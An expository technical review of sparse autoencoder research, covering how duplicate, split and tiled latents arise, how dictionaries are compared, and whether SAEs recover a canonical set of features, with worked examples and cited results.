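- Causal similarity compares how the model's output, such as its scores for the next token, changes when one latent or the other is removed. It is the cosine similarity of these changes, computed over all inputs together.

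Even if an SAE reconstructs every input perfectly, the decoder similarity of two units does not limit their activation similarity, or vice versa. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two extreme pairs.

In one pair, every activation vector is zg, a fixed direction g at a varying strength z. Both latents have the direction g, but one has activation z only when z is at most 2, and the other only when z is above 2. This is a split by strength, so the two never fire together. (A single ReLU latent couldn't switch off again as z grew, but a real split can also depend on other directions, such as those that represent context.)

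In the other pair, every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. One latent adds g₁, the other adds g₂, and both have activation z on every input.

The latents in the perpendicular pair are interchangeable as detectors, so either one is enough to tell when both fire. They are not interchangeable for changing the model's behaviour, because adding g₁ may have a different effect from adding g₂. The latents in the split pair have identical directions, so adding either direction would change the model in the same way, but each latent misses the inputs that the other detects. By the definition of duplication used here, only the perpendicular pair are duplicates.

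Causal similarity depends on both of the other comparisons. If the output is linear in the activations, causal similarity equals the activation similarity times the cosine similarity of the two directions' effects on the output, so it can never exceed the activation similarity. For the split pair it is 0 because the latents are never active on the same input, even though their directions have identical effects. To discover that the effects match, a researcher would have to artificially add each direction to the same inputs.

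Nearly identical directions can also have opposite effects. If u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, two latents that point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a decoder similarity of 0.98. But if only the v component affects the later layers, one latent raises the scores that the other lowers. This pair is a constructed example, not one found in a trained SAE, but it shows that high decoder similarity doesn't prove that two latents have the same function.

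Researchers often count two latents as the same if their decoder similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. By this rule, A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the vision model CLIP. An ordinary SAE had a latent for beer bottles. In a dictionary trained by another method, five latents each had a decoder similarity above 0.7 with it, but only about 0.5 with one another. The five responded to different details, such as bottle necks and bubbles. Geometry explains the lower figure, because two directions that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third, and have nothing else in common, have a cosine of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other.

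### Comparing whole dictionaries

Matching latents one by one works badly when one dictionary has split a feature that the other represents with a single latent. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. To compare SAE A with SAE B, they proceed as follows:

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1 in each SAE.
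2. Set the cost of moving weight from latent j in A to latent k in B at 2(1 − activation similarity).
3. Find the plan that moves all of A's weight onto B's latents at the lowest total cost, so that each latent in B receives exactly its own weight. A small extra term spreads the plan slightly and guarantees that there is only one solution.

The plan shows what share of each latent's weight goes to each counterpart. When a latent splits, a piece that holds a share s of its weight has an activation similarity of √s with the original latent. Four equal pieces therefore each have a similarity of 0.5. The table compares this with other outcomes for one latent in isolation, without the extra term.

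| Counterparts in the other SAE | Similarity of each to the original | Share of weight sent to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identical latent | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Two copies at half strength | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Two equal pieces | 0.71 | 50% | 0.59 |
| Four equal pieces | 0.50 | 25% | 1 |

A rule requiring a similarity of 0.7 would reject all four quarters, although together they reproduce the original exactly. The similarities also provide a check on whether the pieces are complete. If latents never fire together, the squares of their similarities to the original add up to at most 1, and they reach 1 only if the pieces cover all the original's activity and each piece is proportional to the original wherever that piece fires.

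Absorption also produces a recognisable pattern in the plan. If a general latent loses 20 per cent of its weight to a more specific one, the plan sends 80 per cent to what remains of the general latent and 20 per cent to the absorbing latent. Suvorikova and colleagues derive this for a model in which the strengths of the two features are proportional whenever they occur together.

These patterns are exact only when the latents involved are isolated from the rest of the dictionary. In a full comparison, all latents compete for the same weight. Two copies at half strength each have a quarter of the original's average squared activation, so together they can receive only about half of its weight. The rest of the original's weight has to go to unrelated latents, which makes the dictionaries look more different than they are.

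In SAEs trained on a very small language model, TinyStories-1M, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents that both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sent 99 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this was only 55 per cent of the weight the second received, so the first looks like roughly half of the second. With the same SAEs, the shares differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests, so the result also depends on the text.

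### What an exact copy costs

Replacing a latent that has activation z with two latents that have the same direction and activations αz and (1 − α)z doesn't change the reconstruction. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce any such division, because multiplying a latent's encoder weights and offset by α multiplies its activation by α.

The effect of duplication on the training loss depends on the sparsity penalty. As *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* notes, the L0 and L1 penalties are sums with a separate term for each latent, so the penalty for a set of copies is easy to calculate. The table gives this penalty when the copies share the activation equally.

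| Penalty | One latent | Two copies | n copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents (L0) | 1 | 2 | n |
| Sum of activations (L1) | z | z | z |
| Sum of squared activations | z² | z²/2 | z²/n |

A penalty on L0 discourages copies. TopK has a similar effect, because a pair of copies takes up two of the k places and leaves one fewer for other features. A squared penalty would favor dividing every feature among as many copies as possible. L1 is neutral, because two copies that divide an activation z into αz and (1 − α)z still have a total of αz + (1 − α)z = z.

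Near-copies add almost nothing to the L1 penalty either. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, reconstructing a vector halfway between them takes only 2.6 per cent more total activation than a single latent aligned with that vector would need.

Each copy takes up a place in the dictionary that another feature could use, and exact copies are unstable under L1 in Dalili and Mahdavi's setting. Even so, training may not remove a near-copy.

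### Can training merge duplicates?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that training removes latents with similar encoders but not latents with similar decoders. Their argument has four steps:

1. If two latents have almost the same encoder weights, they fire on the same inputs at the same strength.
2. A single latent whose decoder direction is the sum of theirs could replace both without changing the reconstruction.
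3. The replacement lowers the sparsity penalty, so training already limits this kind of redundancy.
4. The usual loss doesn't directly penalise similar decoder directions, so these can persist.

They conclude that redundancy should be measured on decoders. The distinction is useful, but the steps don't hold in every case.

Step 1 leaves out the offsets and thresholds. Two latents with identical encoder weights but different offsets can fire on different inputs. If one fires whenever a weighted sum exceeds 0 and the other only when it exceeds 1, the second fires on a subset of the inputs that activate the first.

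Step 3 depends on the penalty. When decoder directions must have length one, the merged latent needs a larger activation to make up for the length of the summed direction. The table gives the total activation for two latents that each have an activation of 1.

| Decoder similarity | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1.84 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

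Under L1, merging two latents reduces the penalty less when their decoders are more alike, and not at all when they are exact copies. The incentive to merge is therefore weakest for the most redundant latents. Under TopK, merging always frees one of the k slots, regardless of the angle between the decoders.

Step 4 holds for latents that fire on different inputs, as in a split. But when latents with similar decoders fire together, L0 and TopK discourage the redundancy, even though they don't compare the decoders.

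Zhang and Wang also took pairs of latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 and recorded the tokens on which each latent fired. For comparison, they matched some of these pairs with pairs from the same SAE that fired about as often but had a decoder similarity below 0.3.

| Where the two latents fire | Similar decoders | Dissimilar decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
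| One mostly within the other's tokens | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Nearly separate tokens | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partly overlapping tokens | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Pairs that fire on nearly the same tokens are thus at least as common as pairs that fire separately, so training often leaves both members of a co-firing pair in place. Pairs with similar decoders include duplicates, splits and pairs closer to a parent and child. This doesn't directly refute the claim about encoders, because the categories ignore encoder weights and how strongly the units fire.

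### Relearned features in Switch SAEs

Some designs force an SAE to learn the same direction more than once. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided an SAE into smaller "experts" to reduce the compute needed for training. A small trained network, called a router, sends each activation vector to a single expert, which reconstructs it with its own latents.

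No router can sort features perfectly into groups that never occur together. If a feature appears in inputs that go to two different experts, both experts have to learn it. To look for such duplicates, Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small and found each decoder direction's nearest neighbour. In Switch SAEs, 5 to 10 per cent of directions had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with none in ordinary TopK SAEs of the same width.

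The contrast arises from whether copies compete for active slots. In an ordinary TopK SAE, two copies that fire together waste one of the k slots. In a Switch SAE, copies in different experts never fire together, so their activation similarity is exactly 0 and neither takes a slot from the other. Mudide and colleagues call them duplicates, but by the definitions used here they are pieces of a split, and the router sets the boundary between them.

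They estimate that these near-copies reduce the dictionary's capacity by up to 10 per cent. If the copies came only in pairs, the loss would be closer to half the measured proportion, because one member of each pair would still be useful. But a plot of the encoder directions also showed tight groups of several latents from different experts, and a greater share of a larger group is redundant. Near-copies were less common when the SAE allowed more active latents.

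Switch SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK SAEs of the same width, which is consistent with this loss of capacity. They still reconstructed activations better for a given amount of computation, so some repetition may be acceptable when the aim is to reduce the computation used in training.

### An audit of redundancy

Zhang and Wang measured redundancy in more than 600 SAEs as part of a broader evaluation. They argue that an SAE's latents should form a basis of "atomic interpretable units", a set of coordinates in which it makes sense to explain what a model is doing. They derive five requirements:

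- Each concept has only one latent.
- The latents cover every concept.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- Every latent is in use.
- Few latents are active on any input.

The requirement of one latent per concept rules out both duplication and splitting. One study tested this requirement by counting pairs of latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. As evidence that decoder similarity tracks meaning, the study used a language model to describe the latents and compared the descriptions of about 95,000 pairs. Pairs with more similar decoders had more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This correlation is clear but too weak to show whether a particular pair has the same meaning.

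They also ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had, on average, 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active latents overall. This quarter had more redundant partners per latent than the overall average in 71.5 per cent of SAEs. Redundancy was thus concentrated among the latents that contribute most to reconstructions and that an interpreter is most likely to encounter.

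The worst cases fit the calculation for exact copies. Of the ten configurations with the most redundant pairs per dominant latent, nine used an L1 penalty (seven standard ReLU SAEs and two gated SAEs). The tenth was a JumpReLU SAE, and none used TopK. The most extreme, a 65,536-latent SAE trained on a one-layer model, had about 148 redundant pairs per dominant latent. However, Zhang and Wang did not match the designs for sparsity, so the form of the penalty may not be the only cause. The count also includes pairs that fire on different tokens, which L1 would allow in any case.

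In a form of redundancy called "feature sharding", two latents have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoders, and they fire in different contexts. In the terms used here, this is a split. In one pair from a TopK SAE on Pythia-160m, one latent fired on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". Their decoder similarity was 0.74. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

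To test whether the two directions affected the model in the same way, Zhang and Wang added each to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active, such as "The committee's primary". Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its score by averages of 0.56 and 0.61. Such a test can reveal a shared function that causal similarity misses in latents that never fire together. But the evidence is narrow because it covers only one word, which the researchers chose after exploring the model. Two directions that both make nouns more likely could produce the same result while differing in their effects on other words.

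It is also hard to tell how often such splits are refinements. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol examined contexts for pairs of latents that had similar decoders but fired on almost entirely different tokens. In 15.8 per cent of pairs, it consistently classified the two latents as different subclasses of one category. In one such pair, one latent fired on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". For just over half of the pairs, the model had too little evidence to judge.

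### How copies inflate agreement between runs

Duplicates can also make a training method look more reliable than it is. Researchers often train an SAE several times from different random starting points and check whether it learns the same directions. To score this, they commonly pair the directions from two runs one to one and average the pairs' cosine similarities.

Suppose each run has 200 latents. Half match perfectly between the runs, and the others have an average similarity of 0.3, so the score is 0.65. If both runs replaced 50 of their poorly matched latents with copies of well-matched ones, the score would rise to 0.83, even though the runs would not agree on any additional direction and each would represent 50 fewer features.

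Choi and colleagues observed this effect while testing ConSDL, a method that optimises the activations for each input instead of using an encoder. They compared the full method with a version without its penalty on similar latents that fire together, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents for both.

| Model | Penalty on similar latents | Duplicates | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 5,564 | 0.85 |
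| CLIP | Yes | 1 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-160m | No | 3,191 | 0.84 |
| Pythia-160m | Yes | 0 | 0.81 |

The versions with thousands of duplicates scored higher on agreement between runs. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates before comparing runs, those scores fell, while the full method's stayed high. An agreement score therefore means little without a count of near-identical directions in each run.

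### Duplicates in older dictionary learning

Researchers in signal processing had studied near-identical directions, or "atoms", long before SAEs. They measure the problem with mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in a dictionary. In 2003, David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that if a combination of fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

atoms reproduces an input exactly, no other combination is as sparse, and minimising L1 will find it. A single pair of exact copies makes μ equal to 1, so the limit falls to 1 and the guarantee no longer covers any input that needs an atom.

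The guarantee is too strict for most SAEs, even without copies. Suvorikova and colleagues cite Lloyd Welch's lower bound on the average squared cosine between directions when there are more directions than dimensions. For a dictionary of about 16,000 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the bound implies that μ is at least 0.019. The guarantee then covers at most 26 active latents, but the SAE with the gap at "short" averaged 59.

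K-SVD, an algorithm that Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, replaces near-copies during training. It alternates between finding sparse activations for the data and updating the atoms one at a time. If the absolute cosine between two atoms exceeds a threshold, it replaces one of them with the training example that the dictionary reconstructs worst, scaled to length one.

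The rule is safe in K-SVD because every atom is available for every input, so the remaining atom can take over from the one removed. In a Switch SAE, however, a near-copy in another expert cannot take over, so the expert that lost its latent could no longer represent the feature.

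## Factors that do not fit in one unit

Using one unit per factor works only if a single number can describe the factor, and an angle doesn't fit on a single scale. If a unit records an angle as a number from 0 to 360, then 359 degrees and 1 degree are at opposite ends of the scale although they are almost the same direction. Carbonneau and colleagues give this jump as a reason not to insist on one unit per factor. Using two units, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, avoids the jump.

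Whatever scale is used, a single unit's value must either jump at some angle or be the same for some pair of opposite directions. If the value f changes smoothly with the angle θ, the difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) reverses sign when θ increases by 180°, so it must be zero somewhere along the way. At that point, the unit has the same value for two opposite directions, so its value cannot distinguish them.

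An SAE usually needs more than two latents to represent an angle, because its activations cannot be negative. Starting from the centre of the circle, two latents can reach only the points between their directions. Reaching every point takes at least three latents, or four if sine and cosine each have one latent for positive values and one for negative values. Two would be enough if the offset were outside the circle, but both would then be active almost all the time. The SAE can also use many local detectors that each fire on a small range of angles, although representing the angle requires no more than four latents.

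### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift separates it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds never occur together. Points spread around a circle meet neither condition, because the cosine limits the sine's possible values and both are usually non-zero.

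*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and measured how far each reconstruction could be reduced to lower-dimensional features. Of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 small, one represented the days of the week, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, respectively. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

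Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143. The researchers then set the activation's position on the circle to that of a different starting day or month, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but answered only 10 month questions correctly, so having the circles doesn't guarantee that a model can do the arithmetic.

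*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base 10 and then converting 14 to February, so the models may not do the arithmetic by moving around the circle. This is compatible with the interventions, which show that the models read the starting month from the circle but don't show how they add to it.

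Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday on Mistral's circle and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this reading in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activation by similar amounts.

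Moving activations halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle changed it by between one and two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, activations mostly moved inwards from one of the two days rather than along the arc between them.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. If so, an SAE with one latent per day would describe the model well. The days would also be less irreducible than they look. If they were seven exact, equally common points, a line through any two would contain two sevenths of the data, which would make them partly a mixture by Engels and colleagues' definition. But weekdays have only seven values, so the result may not extend to colour or temperature.

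### Local detectors in brains and vision networks

Neuroscientists have long known that brains represent continuous variables with local detectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compares SAE latents with cells in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, and with cells in the visual cortex that each respond most strongly to edges at a certain angle. A cell's tuning curve plots its response against the variable. These curves overlap, so the variable's value can be worked out from the whole population but not from one cell.

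An early parallel comes from the artificial vision network InceptionV1. As Engels and colleagues recount, Chris Olah and colleagues found in 2020 that it combines line detectors into curve detectors. A curve can face in any direction, so detecting all curves takes a family of detectors, each tuned to a different orientation.

The curve detectors are the network's own units, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could divide a circle among several units, each covering one arc, even if the network represents the circle with two smooth coordinates.

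### What an SAE gains by tiling a circle

Suppose n latents point in equally spaced directions from the centre of a circle of radius 1, and each point on the circle is reconstructed exactly from its two nearest latents. The total activation, averaged over the circle, is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents | Range on which each fires | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240° | 1.65 |
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 |
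| 8 | 90° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.01 |

The L1 penalty thus keeps falling as the tiles get smaller, but by less and less. The SAEs trained on a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* showed this pattern with 4, 8 and 24 latents, and dozens of latents could tile the circle before the loss levelled off.

Those latents could have represented other features instead. Suppose a circular factor occurs on 10 per cent of inputs, and one more tile would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.001, which lowers the average loss by 0.0001. A latent for a missing feature might lower the loss by 0.9 whenever the feature occurs, but if the feature occurs only once in 100,000 inputs, the average falls by 0.000009. The extra tile lowers the SAE's average loss about eleven times as much, though it is probably not eleven times as useful to an interpreter.

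The scaling study turns this trade-off into a model of how an SAE divides N latents among features. It makes two assumptions about the features, ranked from most to least common:

- The i-th feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A larger α means that features become rare more quickly down the ranking.
- The loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β). A larger β means that the loss falls faster as the feature gains latents.

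At the best allocation, one more latent would save the same amount wherever it went. The number of latents for the i-th feature is then proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)), and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the number of features found grows as N^0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide finds only about five times as many. A single frequently occurring manifold (a feature with a curved or multi-dimensional shape) can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

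### Whether real SAEs do this

The study leaves this question open because the true values of α and β are unknown. It ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fired, and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. From this, the study suggests an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in its model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, on the harmless side of the threshold. The estimate is weak in any case, because absorption and tiling both change how often latents fire.

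For SAEs trained on artificial data from the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis.

An SAE's simple encoder may explain the difference. A latent that fires when the input's component along its direction exceeds 0.9 will fire within 26 degrees of that direction at distance 1 from the centre, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. Only a threshold of zero gives the same range at every distance, and that range is half the circle. Small tiles therefore work poorly when the distance varies, although a perfect encoder could still benefit from them.

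Distance seems to vary in language models. The circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 were closer to cones, with a radius that depended on how strongly the feature was active. According to the scaling study, this is probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

Its researchers also looked for tiles directly, since many latents on one small shape should have nearly identical neighbours. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had such neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above a cosine similarity of 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, these neighbours had all stopped firing. In an SAE with an L1 penalty on Inception-v1, a larger share of latents had very similar neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty hardly discourages.

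### Concept manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested tiling on nine known concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, such as a person's age or the temperature outside, the researchers collected text in which that property varied and recorded the layer 19 activations at the last token. The activations for temperature and age formed curved lines, while those for days formed a circle, years a helix and colours a bowl-like surface. The researchers then trained SAEs of five designs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens of general text.

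By their definition, an SAE captures a shape compactly if one small group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. They tested this as follows:

1. Pick the latent whose decoder direction explains most of the variation in the concept's activations.
2. Remove that direction, and pick the latent that explains most of what remains. Repeat to build a larger group.
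3. At each size, reconstruct the activations using only the latents in the group.

Averaged over concepts and designs, the reconstructions kept improving as units were added, well past the number of dimensions, before levelling off. The researchers conclude that this was dilution, the overlapping form of tiling, in which the group of units is often about ten times larger than the shape needs.

Their standard is somewhat too strict. A circle occupies two dimensions but normally needs three or four non-negative latents, so even an efficient SAE could seem to use twice as many latents as it should. But that wouldn't explain a tenfold excess.

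Tuning curves show that most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents that fired on a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Both kinds of latent are meaningful, because years are written in digits. But an interpreter could not learn from any single latent that the model arranges the years along a helix.

In a controlled test, the researchers mixed 48 artificial shapes, four per input, and varied the number of latents allowed to be active at once from 3 to 25. With a low limit, the SAE cut the shapes into pieces. A moderate limit gave compact capture, and a high one gave dilution. Allowing more active latents, which stopped general latents from disappearing in Peng and colleagues' SAEs, can therefore spread factors in a different way, through dilution.

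### A line that takes two latents

Even a factor with one dimension can need two latents. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Many came in antipodal pairs, whose directions are almost exactly opposite. The researchers scored pairs of latents by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. A perfectly antipodal pair scores 1, because both similarities are −1. Most latents that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9 with another latent.

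These pairs could have been an artefact of training, so Sun and colleagues removed the directions of all the dense latents from the activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect. The density must therefore come from the network, even if the division into pairs comes from the SAE. One pair, taken together, closely tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token, but Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

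Dorrell calculated when a variable on a single line should get two latents under an L1 penalty. When the penalty is small, the best offset is the geometric median, which on a line is the ordinary median. There are two cases:

- **The variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs.** The median is then the minimum. All other values lie on one side of it, and one latent is enough. For the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the offset is 0 and the total activation is 3.
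- **The variable is above its minimum more than half the time.** The median then lies between the extremes, and values on each side need a latent of their own. For 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3, an offset of 1 gives a total of 5, compared with 6 for one latent and an offset of 0.

Even a distant cluster of values doesn't require a third latent, because it lies on one of the same two rays from the offset. The offset is the median, so neither latent can fire on more than half of the inputs. No dense latent in Sun and colleagues' SAEs fired on more than half of the inputs either, but those SAEs used JumpReLU and TopK, and the proof covers only L1.

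The pairs disappear when activations can be negative. Dorrell cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that they don't form with AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the k activations furthest from zero, positive or negative. One latent can then cover both sides of the offset, with a positive activation on one side and a negative one on the other. An antipodal pair is therefore a split caused by restricting the SAE to non-negative activations. A search for similar decoder directions would miss it, because the two latents' directions have a cosine similarity close to −1 rather than 1.

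### Groups of latents as units

If an angle needs several latents, it may be better to treat the whole group as the unit, or the subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that its directions span. An antipodal pair would count as one line and a tiled circle as one plane. The test of completeness could then be whether a factor stays within one subspace.

Subspaces also seem more stable than latents. The study of concept manifolds compared SAEs of different designs and found that their decoder directions matched poorly, but that on inputs from a single concept, their activations arranged the concept's values in much the same way. Engels and colleagues found something similar for weekdays in Mistral 7B. A plane they identified from SAE latents at layer 8 worked almost as well for changing the model's answers at layer 6, while a circle fitted directly to the layer 8 activations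 had almost no effect at layer 6.

But researchers must first find the group, and checking every possibility is impractical because a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 6 trillion possible groups of three. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reasoning that an SAE covers a circle with many latents that point in similar directions. This method fails if the latents are few and perpendicular, or if they cover distant parts of a shape. In a small test in the concept-manifold study, with three latents for each of three concepts, decoder similarity didn't recover the groups, but measures of which latents fire together did.

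The study's preferred method borrows the Ising model from physics. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i fires on an input and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the left sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires in general. Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents favour or exclude each other once all the others are taken into account. Each way of representing a shape should leave a different pattern:

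| Representation | Latents in the group | Links between them (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About one per dimension | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | Mixed |

The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to one SAE without labels. It also found an unexpected group for imprecision in scientific measurements. But most SAEs in the study showed dilution, which leaves the least distinct pattern. Some latents also respond to several concepts, which blurs the boundaries between groups. The researchers describe the method as a workaround until SAEs can represent whole shapes directly.

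Researchers also have to name a group, and its individual latents may not suggest a name. Engels and colleagues could interpret only a few of their highest-scoring groups, and were unsure whether the rest had no clear meaning or had one they failed to recognise. Even a plausible name can misdescribe the points between known values. For example, calling the weekday circle "time of the week" implies that the points between Monday and Tuesday represent hours, but Gupta and colleagues found no sign of this in their interventions.

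## Whether there is one true set of features to recover

The conjecture by Bricken and colleagues about an ideal set of features, which they also called "true features", makes three claims:

1. The network has a fixed set of fine-grained features, whatever dictionary a researcher trains.
2. Features with similar meanings lie close together.
3. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for all of them, so each latent covers a group of neighbouring features. The dictionary is then a "summary" of the full set.

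If all three claims are true, dictionary width matters little, since a wider dictionary gives the same picture in more detail. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or features are just a convenient description. They had some evidence that latents aren't specific to one network. They trained dictionaries on two one-layer transformers with different random seeds, and the median latent in one had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

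On the rival view, the network uses the broader features, and the fine latents are combinations of these that training creates to reduce the sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "blue square" latent for a network that represents colours and shapes separately.

Both views predict clusters of latents with similar directions, so the clusters cannot decide between them. The views differ on other points:

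| | If the true features are fine | If fine latents are combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A fine latent resembles | Mainly one broad latent | Several broad latents |
| Rebuilding it from a few broad latents | Loses something the network uses | Loses nothing the network uses |
| As the dictionary widens, its latents | Settle on a fixed set | Keep changing to cover new combinations |

### Moving latents between dictionaries

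Leask and colleagues tested these ideas with "SAE stitching", moving latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measuring the reconstruction error. A latent that lowers the error supplies information the narrower SAE lacks. If adding a latent raises the error, the combined SAE is probably adding the same thing twice, and the new latent should replace an old one instead.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the narrower SAE. For GPT-2 small, they called latents below 0.7 "novel" and the rest "reconstruction latents". They added the novel latents one at a time, then replaced the narrower SAE's latents with groups of reconstruction latents that resembled them.

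Adding all the novel latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768 lowered the squared error by almost 10 per cent. The wider SAE's error was about 18 per cent lower than the narrower one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement. One novel latent fired on "make sure", and its similarity to its nearest matches in the narrower SAE was only about 0.3. On inputs where it fired, the narrower SAE's error was 0.77 higher than the wider one's, compared with 0.48 higher on other inputs.

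A narrow dictionary is therefore an incomplete summary, because it misses some features altogether. This counts against the third claim of the conjecture but not against the existence of a fixed set. The rival view also predicts missing features, since latents for common combinations take up places in the dictionary. The reconstruction latents are stronger evidence for the rival view. Some of them resembled several latents in the narrower SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". Swapping them in also usually reduced the number of active latents, as expected if they represent combinations.

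The cut-off is a weakness of the method, because cosine similarities vary continuously. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after exploring their data. In GPT-2, a latent with a similarity of 0.69 counts as novel, although almost half of its squared length lies along an existing direction. Some mixtures of existing directions would also count as novel. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the cut-off, but an equal mixture of three has a cosine of only 0.58. The fall in error shows that the novel group as a whole contains new information, but not that every latent in it does.

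### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues also trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

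Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and asked it to pick that latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest latent direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse.

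This result only partly matches what the rival view predicts. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions, which is far above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But it would have explained all of the variance if every decoder direction were a pure combination such as "blue square".

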